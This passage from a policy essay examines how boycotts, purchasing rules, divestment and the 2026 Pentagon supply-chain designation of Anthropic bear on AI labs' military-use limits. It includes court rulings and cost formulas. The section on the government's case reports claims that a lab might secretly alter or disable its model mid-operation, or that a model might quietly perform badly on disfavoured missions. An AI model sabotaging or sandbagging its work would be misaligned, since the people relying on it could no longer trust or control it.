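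The argument from democratic authority is harder to answer because it applies to contract terms as much as to sales. But it depends on checks and balances working, and Crist abandoned it within days, writing that he had hoped they would provide a remedy and that they had not.

 

### What separated the firms that moved

| Case | Who pressed | What they could withhold | Money at stake | What the firm did | Did it last? |
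|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Staff, researchers | Scarce engineers | A few million dollars at first | Let the contract expire | About seven years |
| Chef and ICE, 2019 | A former employee, staff | Code, soon replaced | $95,500 a year | Promised not to renew | Unclear after the 2020 sale |
| GitHub and ICE, 2019–20 | Staff, open-source developers | Labour, hosted projects | Under $200,000 | Kept the contract | – |
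| Microsoft and AnyVision, 2020 | Reporters, campaigners | Nothing directly | Part of a $74m investment | Sold its stake | Yes |
| Amazon Rekognition, 2020 | Civil rights groups, researchers, staff | Little | Very small | Halted police use | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Staff, reporters | Labour | Not public | Cut off some services | Other Israeli contracts continued |
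| Google and Amazon, Nimbus, from 2021 | Staff | Labour | $1.2bn | Kept the contract | – |
| Spotify and Helsing, 2025 | Musicians, listeners | Songs, subscriptions | €600m investment | Ek kept the stake | – |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Staff | Labour | Up to $200m, by press reports | Signed | – |

Nine well-known cases can't establish a rule, and the list omits obscure failures. Most of the firms that changed course gave up something small, but a small contract doesn't guarantee that a firm will drop it. GitHub defended one hardly bigger than Chef's. Google's Pentagon deal was small too, at $200 million, or about 0.05% of its parent company's yearly revenue of over $400 billion. GitHub and Google were probably protecting their standing with a government that buys from them, regulates them and can sue them.

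Press reports with evidence of a specific abuse seem to matter more than the number of protesters. Microsoft retreated twice after such reports, and in the Unit 8200 case they moved the company after more than a year of protest had not. This is discouraging for classified work, because reporters rarely learn what a model did. Only the Rekognition case involved the prospect of a law, and Amazon's halt continued after Congress lost interest in passing one.

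Maven is the only case in which something hard to replace was clearly at stake. Chef replaced Vargo's code within days, and an AI lab could do the same if a developer withdrew code it used. Some registries also now prevent developers from withdrawing code the way he did. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, has restricted removals since 2016, when one programmer's withdrawal of an 11-line package broke thousands of projects.

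Paying customers did not decide the outcome in any of the nine cases. Only Spotify's subscribers visibly tried to, and too few of them cancelled to matter. At Chef, where customers had the clearest invitation to complain, Crist called keeping the contract "a principled decision", then thanked his employees for changing his mind.

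## When have procurement standards and divestment changed what companies do?

The customers in those nine cases mostly acted one at a time, after a scandal had broken. A large buyer can instead put its objections in its purchasing rules, so suppliers know beforehand which conduct will lose them a sale. Investors have tried something similar through divestment, which means selling or refusing to hold a firm's shares because of its conduct. Purchasing rules have changed how some companies behave, especially small suppliers that depend on a few big buyers. Divestment seems to have had little effect through share prices, though it may have helped in other ways.

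### Apartheid and Burma

A selective purchasing rule has to name a practice, provide a way to identify the suppliers that engage in it, and take sales away from them. American cities and states used such rules widely against South Africa's apartheid government in the 1980s. Stumberg (2000), in *Preemption & Human Rights*, counts 25 states and 164 local governments that either adopted such a rule or told their pension funds to sell shares in companies active in South Africa.

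Stumberg calls the South Africa campaign "one of the most successful human rights campaigns in history", but he co-wrote a legal brief defending a later law of the same kind. His count also doesn't separate purchasing rules from share sales, so it can't show which did more. Many American companies left South Africa in those years, but they were also facing federal sanctions, political unrest and a weak economy. Some left mostly in name, including IBM and General Motors, which sold their South African subsidiaries to local managers who went on selling their products.

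In June 1996, Massachusetts applied a copy of its anti-apartheid rule to Burma, whose military government had ignored the result of the 1990 election. The state kept a list of companies doing business there and required bidders for state contracts to disclose under oath any business they did with the country. A listed company could still win a contract, but only if every unlisted company's bid was more than 10% higher.

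The best evidence on the effects of Massachusetts's Burma law comes from the lawsuit that ended it. The state bought more than $2 billion of goods and services a year, according to the First Circuit appeals court's ruling, *National Foreign Trade Council v. Natsios* (1999). The law's restricted purchase list had 346 companies on it, 44 of them American. Three members of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, cited the law as their reason for leaving Burma. Two more cited human rights, and 34 members were still on the list. So the law drove out fewer than one in ten of the members it affected.

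The council was suing to overturn the law, so it had a reason to look for members the law had hurt, but both sides accepted these facts. Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Kodak and Philips also left Burma in 1996, when several cities had similar laws and campaigners were pressing companies directly, so it's hard to say how much the Massachusetts law contributed.

The state rarely had to use the penalty, and only one of the council's member companies had a bid marked up by 10%. The companies that left did so because of what the law might cost them, much as Baron's theory of boycotts would predict.

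### Why the Supreme Court struck the Burma law down

Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that the state law had to give way. The opinion found three conflicts:

- Congress had let the president tighten, lift or waive sanctions as Burma's conduct changed. The state law had no end date, which left the president with less to bargain with.
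- Congress had limited the sanctions to Americans and to new investment. Massachusetts also penalised foreign companies and ordinary trade.
- Congress had told the president to build a joint strategy with other countries. The state law had instead brought formal protests from foreign governments.

Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not decide whether states may ever use their purchasing to influence foreign affairs. The First Circuit had gone further, holding that the law would be unconstitutional even without the federal sanctions, although it allowed that the law may have been "a catalyst for federal sanctions".

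The ruling is a serious problem for any state that wants to stop buying from labs with "any lawful use" contracts. A state law against such purchases would punish companies for dealing with the federal government itself, and courts have long held that states may not discriminate against firms for that reason. Congress can give states permission, as it did in 2007 for companies working in Sudan's oil and arms industries, but it is unlikely to let them penalize the Pentagon's own suppliers.

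The California cities of Richmond, Berkeley and Oakland adopted "sanctuary contracting" ordinances from 2018 onwards, restricting city contracts with companies that supply data or surveillance services to ICE. These are probably the closest existing rules to a purchasing standard for AI labs. There seems to be no report of a supplier giving up its ICE work to keep one of these cities as a customer, which is unsurprising given how little a mid-sized city buys. A court might well strike down the ordinances if a supplier sued.

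States and cities have a stronger legal position when they set conditions on the service they buy. A state university could therefore require a lab to announce changes to its usage policy, even if it couldn't refuse to buy because the lab works for the Pentagon. Private companies can generally refuse suppliers for any reason. States also buy a lot, and Stumberg puts their purchasing at $730 billion in 1996, compared with $199 billion for the federal government, though the state figure seems to include local governments.

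### Tomatoes

The Fair Food Program is a private purchasing standard with unusually strong enforcement. It grew out of a campaign by farmworkers in Immokalee, Florida, who organised protests and threatened boycotts of fast-food chains until the chains pressured their supplier farms.

Chains that join the Fair Food Program pay a small premium on each pound of produce, which goes to the workers, and agree to buy only from farms in good standing. The program's code covers wages, hours, housing, health and safety, and complaints, with a separate category of "zero tolerance" offences (Fair Food Program, 2022). The Fair Food Standards Council audits the farms and investigates workers' complaints. According to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, the farmworkers' group, a suspended farm can't sell to participating buyers until it has fixed the problem and passed a new audit.

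ProPublica describes how lost orders affected Pacific, a tomato grower whose former labour contractors went to prison for forced labour. The supermarket chain Publix paused its orders, and after a public outcry Whole Foods stopped buying from Pacific too. The case supports the idea that lost orders matter, but Pacific had started making changes before Publix paused its orders.

The coalition says buyers had paid more than $50 million in premiums by July 2025, or roughly $3.5 million a year since 2011. That is a meaningful sum for low-paid workers, but it doesn't measure abuse. Most of the evidence about abuse comes from the programme's own monitors, who are well placed to see it but are not independent.

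A tomato grower is in a far weaker position than an AI lab. A few chains buy a large part of the crop, and a grower who loses them has to find other buyers within days or let the tomatoes rot. In the break-even formula given earlier, the resale fraction r is close to 0 for a suspended farm but can be close to 1 for a lab short of chips.

The farmworkers' strategy would be easier to copy. They couldn't influence farms through their own shopping, so they pressured well-known companies that bought from the farms. People who object to a lab's military work could likewise press a bank or retailer that builds products on the lab's models. Those companies care about their public image, and some spend enough for a lab to take their concerns seriously.

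### Approval before purchase

Some American local governments check the product instead of the supplier. In 2016, Santa Clara County, California, passed a law requiring its agencies to get approval from elected officials before acquiring surveillance technology. San Francisco followed in 2019 and also banned its agencies from using facial recognition. About two dozen places now have similar laws.

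Most of these laws follow much the same process. A police department that wants, for example, software to search camera footage must publish a policy on who may use it, for what, and how long the data will be kept. The council holds a public hearing and votes. Afterwards, the department reports every year on how it used the technology. New York City's law, passed in 2020, requires the police to disclose their tools but gives the council no vote.

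These laws could apply to an AI lab's models if a police force wanted them for surveillance. They would make the use public, which no one has managed to do for the Pentagon's contracts. But councils seem to approve most of what police ask for, and voters can loosen the rules, as San Francisco's did in 2024 when they let the police try new technology for a year before seeking approval. The laws also don't apply to federal agencies such as ICE and the military.

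### Contract terms for API customers

A company that buys API access cannot inspect a classified network, so it could not verify compliance with a standard about what the military does with a model. The company can check what the lab publishes and what the lab tells it. Three contract terms would rely on those checks, though the wording here is only a starting point for a lawyer.

A customer's contract could say, "The lab will give the customer 90 days' written notice before it loosens any rule in its usage policy on weapons, surveillance or military use." Under this term, OpenAI would have had to tell the customer by 12 October 2023 that it was going to delete its ban on military use in January 2024.

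A clause requiring labs to disclose government exceptions could read, "Within 30 days of allowing a government customer a use that the usage policy forbids to others, the lab will describe the type of use, or state that the law prevents it from doing so." Anthropic voluntarily published something similar in June 2024, when it described its exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis. The last part of the clause is needed because labs can't disclose classified terms, but customers would still learn that the lab is withholding something.

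A right to cancel could read, "After either kind of notice, the customer may cancel within 60 days, recover the value of unused prepaid tokens, and keep using the service at the same price for six months while it moves." For the hypothetical firm described earlier, the refund would save $40,000 in forfeited tokens, less than a fifth of the $220,000 cost of moving its agent. The six months of continued service may be worth more, since the firm would otherwise have to rebuild the agent in a hurry.

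These terms restrict a lab very little if it intends to keep its limits, and much more if it expects to drop them. Whether a lab accepts them is therefore evidence of its intentions, though not conclusive, because its lawyers may refuse any unusual clause on principle. A developer who pays by the month can already leave at any time and needs only the first two terms. One who buys through Azure or Amazon has a contract with the cloud company, which would have to obtain the same promises from the lab.

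Most developers accept a lab's standard terms and can't negotiate them. The 250 or so customers who each pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year probably can. Smaller buyers could try to negotiate together, as universities already do for some software through purchasing bodies such as Jisc in Britain.

No company, university or public body appears to have published an AI contract that ties any of these terms to a lab's military work. The closest precedents deal with other subjects:

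- **Data protection.** European law requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to announce new subcontractors in advance, so that the customer can object. Many software contracts then let the customer cancel. The labs already send notices of this kind, so they could presumably add one about their usage policies.
- **Public purchasing of AI.** The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that the city of San José started, publishes a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in about their systems. The European Union has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Both concern the product that the agency receives, not what the supplier sells to anyone else.
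- **University security reviews.** American universities share a standard questionnaire for software suppliers, which now includes questions about AI. Adding a question about government exceptions would cost very little, but a questionnaire takes no sales away unless a university acts on the answers.

Some Anthropic customers asked for cancellation rights in 2026, but they did so because the government had blacklisted the company. Buyers can evidently bring such terms into negotiations when they fear for their own business.

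### Did divestment from South Africa cost anyone money?

Selling a company's shares affects it less directly than refusing to buy its products. When a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses no cash. The sale can affect the company if it lowers the share price, if the new owners vote differently, or if the publicity does some other harm.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for the price effect in the campaign against apartheid. They studied how share prices reacted when legislators or shareholders pressured companies with South African operations, and when companies announced they were leaving. If investors had expected the pressure to hurt, the shares should have fallen on the news. Teoh and colleagues found little discernible effect on the companies, on the banks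 that lent in South Africa, or on the country's financial markets.

Their main explanation is that South Africa was a tiny part of these companies' business. This makes the result less discouraging, because a company that earns 1% of its profit in a country loses little by leaving. Its share price will hardly move whether it stays or goes, and mild pressure may be enough to make it leave. The study measures what the campaign cost shareholders and provides much less evidence on why so many companies left. A $200 million Pentagon contract is similarly small for a lab, though the government's power to retaliate makes refusing it much more expensive.

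NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* reports that about 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s. It quotes Teoh and colleagues, who suggest that the shares mostly passed to investors who cared less. In a 2014 lecture covered by the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch went further and argued that even the federal sanctions of 1986 "seemed to have zero effect economically". Sam Appel, a student campaigning for the University of California to drop its fossil fuel shares, replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one.

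Lenders could hurt South Africa by withholding credit, which shareholders couldn't do. In 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and the government froze repayments on much of its foreign debt. Chase had commercial reasons to worry about unrest in the country, so it wasn't responding only to campaigners. But Stumberg thinks American states and cities helped the campaign reach critical mass, particularly in finance.

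### How much does divestment raise a company's costs?

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much divestment can raise a company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. A higher cost of capital makes some projects unprofitable, so the company grows more slowly. In their formula, the change depends on the share of capital held by investors who refuse to own "dirty" companies, the share of companies that are dirty, and how closely dirty and clean stocks move together.

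The same three quantities determine the answer in the standard textbook model of how investors spread risk. If dirty and clean shares are about equally volatile, that model gives approximately

Δ = M × d × (1 − ρ²) × q / (1 − q)

where

- Δ is the rise in the dirty companies' cost of capital;
- M is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds;
- d is the dirty companies' share of the stock market;
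- ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares;
- q is the fraction of capital that refuses to hold dirty shares.

When some investors refuse to hold dirty shares, the rest have to hold all of them, so each holds more than before, which is where q / (1 − q) comes from. They want a higher return for the added risk, but they can cancel most of it by holding fewer clean shares, which rise and fall at nearly the same times. Only the part they can't cancel, 1 − ρ², raises the return they demand.

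Berk and van Binsbergen put q at just under 2% for the United States and d at about a quarter, and found a very high correlation. They calculate that the cost of capital would rise by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or about $440,000 a year for a company that raised $10 billion. With M at 6%, a conventional figure, the formula above gives the same result if the correlation is about 0.925. They estimate that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the formula gives a rise of nearly 0.9 percentage points.

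They also checked the prediction against the stock index that the largest American social index fund tracks. When a company joined or left the index because its social or environmental rating had changed, its share price barely moved.

Some research suggests larger effects. Studies have found that "sin stocks", such as shares in tobacco and gambling companies, earn higher returns than their risk seems to justify. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2015) calls the extra return a "boycott risk premium" and argues that litigation risk, neglect by investors and trading difficulties can't readily explain it. If this is right, shunned companies pay substantially more for capital. But *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) traces the extra return to these companies' high profitability and cautious investment, which makes it weak evidence that shunning has an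 effect.

A single AI lab is harder to diversify away than a quarter of the stock market. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listed lab made up 2% of the market, was three times as volatile as the average share, and had a correlation of 0.5 with the rest. The formula then needs another factor of nine, because risk grows with the square of volatility. If 2% of capital refused to hold the lab's shares, its cost of capital would rise by about 1.7 basis points, or $1.7 million a year on $10 billion. If a fifth of all capital refused, the rise would be about 20 basis points, and a lab raising $50 billion would pay about $100 million a year more, which equals the annual revenue from a $200 million contract spread over two years. No group close to a fifth of the world's investors has ever agreed to avoid an AI lab.

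### Stigma

In a 2013 report on fossil fuels, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury, then at Oxford University, argued that divestment does little through prices and works mainly by stigmatizing companies. Suppliers, customers and job applicants may then avoid those companies, banks may be less willing to lend to them, and politicians may find it easier to pass laws against the industry. Ansar and his colleagues reviewed earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid, and found that restrictive legislation had followed almost every one.

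The argument is plausible but hard to test. Industries that attract divestment campaigns are already unpopular, so some of the laws would probably have passed anyway. The stigma can also be slow to have any effect. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman two decades ago because of their work on nuclear weapons, and all three still do that work.

Cluster bombs are better evidence that stigma can work. Most countries signed a treaty against them, many funds refused to hold shares in their manufacturers, and in 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, stopped production. Textron blamed falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved, so the treaty and the politicians probably mattered more than the funds.

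The legislative part of this theory has a weakness when applied to AI labs, because the government that would have to pass the law is also the customer. The effect on recruits looks more promising, since a researcher with other offers might well mind working for a company that pension funds refuse to invest in.

### Investors and the AI labs

Large investors have so far been reluctant to exclude technology companies over military work. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of all listed shares in the world, has an ethics council that recommends which companies to exclude. In August 2025, the fund dropped Caterpillar because of how Israel used the company's bulldozers, and the US State Department objected. That November, Norway's parliament paused further ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the existing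 rules could force the fund to sell companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, and so stop being a broad index fund.

The pause fits Berk and van Binsbergen's account of divestment, but from the investor's side. Dropping a bulldozer maker barely affects a fund's returns, but dropping the biggest technology companies would move them far from the market's. Index investors are therefore least willing to sell the companies that matter most for military AI.

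The best-known investor to turn away from a lab in 2026, 1789 Capital, did so for the opposite reason. The venture firm, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, backed out of a planned investment in Anthropic in February, reportedly over the company's politics. Its withdrawal made no visible difference to Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand.

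Investors who keep their shares can vote, and in Broccardo and colleagues' model a binding vote works much better than selling shares. But outside shareholders can't win a binding vote at most of the leading labs.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Can outside shareholders force a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders hold 50.1%; a trust elects most of the board | No |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | No |
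| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with ten votes each | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, also through shares with ten votes each | No |
| Microsoft, Amazon | One vote per share | In principle |

Even where they could win, they seldom come close, as the 2% vote against Amazon's facial recognition sales showed.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share that carries no right to profit. Public investors can buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but even if they all voted to end Anthropic's intelligence work, they could not do so over the founders' opposition. Shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" generally carry no votes. Mowshowitz reads the document as letting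 the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

This structure limits shareholders who want Anthropic to loosen its rules as much as those who want it to tighten them. An investor who thinks the two use limits aren't worth a dispute with the Pentagon can't remove them by voting. Developers who chose Anthropic for those limits are relying on only seven founders and a handful of trustees, but a hostile investor can't buy control from them.

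Investors have more bargaining power before they invest than afterwards. Anthropic will probably need to raise a good deal more money, since its spending commitments are several times the cash it has. A large pension fund could ask for notice of policy changes and a list of government exceptions as a condition of buying new shares. It would have to be prepared not to buy the shares if Anthropic refused, and at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, another investor would probably buy them. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because other investors will step in. They recommend funding worthwhile projects that nobody else would finance.

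## What happens when a government pushes the other way?

A government that wants a lab to loosen its limits can order its suppliers to act, while customers who want strict limits have to persuade each other. The Trump administration gave such an order against Anthropic in February 2026. More than 100 business customers then contacted the company, worried about the possible consequences of dealing with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought.

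### The orders and the laws behind them

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

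Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the 27th Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

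Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws:

- **Section 3252** of the military's procurement code dates from 2010, when Congress worried about tampering with computer parts made abroad. The secretary may exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops, if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them.
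- **Section 4713** comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader, because it applies to "any person", not just an adversary, and its list of harms ends with "otherwise manipulate".

Anthropic had to challenge the first in a federal district court, and it chose the one in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to the second.

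| Measure | Whom it bound | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | The California court blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Same |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Same |
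| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the department's information systems | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The government soon retreated from Hegseth's post. Its lawyers conceded in court that no law let him ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, they also said that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for commercial work, for other federal agencies, and even as a general tool for writing national security software. Those assurances may not apply to the section 4713 designation, which is the one still in force.

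### Why contractors moved so quickly

A customer who joins a boycott over principle pays for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers, whereas the designation gave each contractor a selfish reason to leave. Suppose the hypothetical firm that would pay $220,000 to move its agent to another lab also earned $500,000 a year in profit from military work. It should move if it thinks staying with Claude carries more than a 44% chance of losing one year of that work. If it could lose the work for five years, a 9% chance is enough.

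Contractors had reason to comply with Hegseth's order even if they doubted it was legal. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, pointed out that the department could enforce it by quietly not hiring firms that ignored it. Several law firms advised clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that contracts had been terminated, partnerships had been frozen and members were redesigning products to keep their defence work. The fear also spread beyond defence. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

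The threat led Kindo to drop Claude before any formal designation existed, but most of the founders who spoke to Upstarts Media planned to wait for a formal order.

### The government's case

The government's main claim is that elected officials, not their suppliers, decide how the military uses what it lawfully buys. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". At the February meeting he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto.

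Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, set out the security case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that a model's maker can manipulate it in ways the user can't see, so the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic, he argued, might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Michael later cited two incidents to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had raised questions with one of the department's software suppliers about how the military had used Claude in an operation.

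Some of this is reasonable. A commander can't wait for a supplier's permission, and a model whose makers object to certain missions might perform badly on them without anybody noticing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the argument without the insults. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

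The evidence for sabotage is much weaker. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The department tests each new version before using it, and it had cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting. Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and raised only the risk of a tampered future version. The day after the designation became final, he had emailed Anthropic about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

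None of this refutes the principle, and neither Lin nor Anthropic contested it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its own AI vendor. The lawsuits were about whether the department could also punish the company it had stopped buying from.

### What Anthropic said it would lose

Anthropic's executives described the damage in sworn declarations filed with the lawsuits in March:

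- More than 100 enterprise customers had expressed fear, confusion or doubt about working with the company.
- One customer paused talks on a $15 million deal.
- Customers refused to sign deals worth $80 million in total unless they got the right to cancel.
- The company stood to lose more than $150 million a year in defence revenue.
- Revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent if the measures stood, and total 2026 revenue could fall by anything from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

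Anthropic had mentioned, for scale, that its total revenue since it began selling its models was $5 billion. Some reports mistakenly gave that figure as the predicted loss.

Sales still rose in 2026. The growth rates in the prospectus imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.5 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The $95 million in stalled deals is roughly half a day of third-quarter revenue, and $150 million a year is about 0.2% of annualized third-quarter revenue.

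The government's lawyers used this growth to argue that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because she had suspended most of the measures on 26 March. Companies spent only four weeks under the full set of orders. Anthropic's largest predictions were about what would happen if the orders lasted, so its later sales can't show whether those predictions were right.

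The comparison is more useful for the section 4713 designation, which stayed in force the whole time. Anthropic grew very fast under it, so the designation alone doesn't cripple a lab with enough other customers. It may still have been costly. A loss of $3 billion between April and December would be about $1 billion a quarter, or 6% of third-quarter revenue, which could easily go unnoticed in 47% growth. Customers waiting for computing capacity would also have replaced some of those who left, and some businesses may have come to Anthropic because of the quarrel.

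The $2 billion invented for retaliation in the earlier break-even formula is about right for a full ban, if the executives' estimates were honest. For the narrower designation, $300 million may be closer. At that figure, with no resale of capacity, Anthropic's threshold falls from 3.2% of commercial revenue to about 0.7%. The courts' decisions therefore affect how much pressure customers need to apply.

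The D.C. Circuit ruled five days before the third quarter ended, so the quarter's figures also include almost none of the ruling's effect. After the ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Two courts, opposite answers

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation. It didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the department continued removing it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

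Anthropic did worse in Washington, where three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing during the war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

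On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She gave three main reasons:

- **Retaliation.** The First Amendment forbids the government to punish speech, and Michael's own memorandum named Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms in silence. But it also told the court that it feared secret tampering whatever the contract permitted, so by its own account Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing.
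- **Due process.** Anthropic had no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them. It could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could reach into a deployed model.
- **The statute.** An open disagreement about contract terms is not sabotage by an adversary. Hegseth also skipped required steps. He did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, when the department's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

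Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But she held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop dealing with the company, and called that order a "secondary boycott", which puts pressure on a company through the businesses that deal with it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

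Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes both sides. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

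The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the split. But the D.C. Circuit also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, so the courts disagree about more than a definition. Lin considered his action a punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority considered it a security judgement that deserved deference.

If the majority's reading survives, any other lab that adopts Anthropic's use limits and shows that it means them could face the same designation. Customers would then have to offer any such lab more business to outweigh that risk.

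On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and courts grant few such requests. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

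### What Anthropic tells investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute may cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The customers who held up $80 million of deals in March had demanded such protections.

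Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 pages and include the end of humanity. The warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely the losses are. But it shows that Anthropic's lawyers still thought investors needed to know about the designation eight months later, when sales were rising rapidly.

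### Writing "any lawful use" into the rules

The designation affected one company, but contract rules can put the same pressure on every supplier. Hegseth's January memorandum already required the clause in all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause. It would have required AI suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose.

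As drafted, the GSA clause would also have held a contractor responsible for the companies whose models it builds on. A developer selling a document-search tool to the Department of Agriculture would need a lab that accepted the terms, even though neither the tool nor the department has anything to do with war. Such a rule would give downstream developers a reason to press the labs for looser limits. A lab that refused would lose its own federal sales and the business of every developer who sells to the government.

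Civilian agencies are a much larger group of customers than the military's AI offices, and many ordinary software firms sell to them. A rule like this could therefore cost a lab more than the section 4713 designation does, without the government making any accusation that a court could review.

### May developers organise a boycott?

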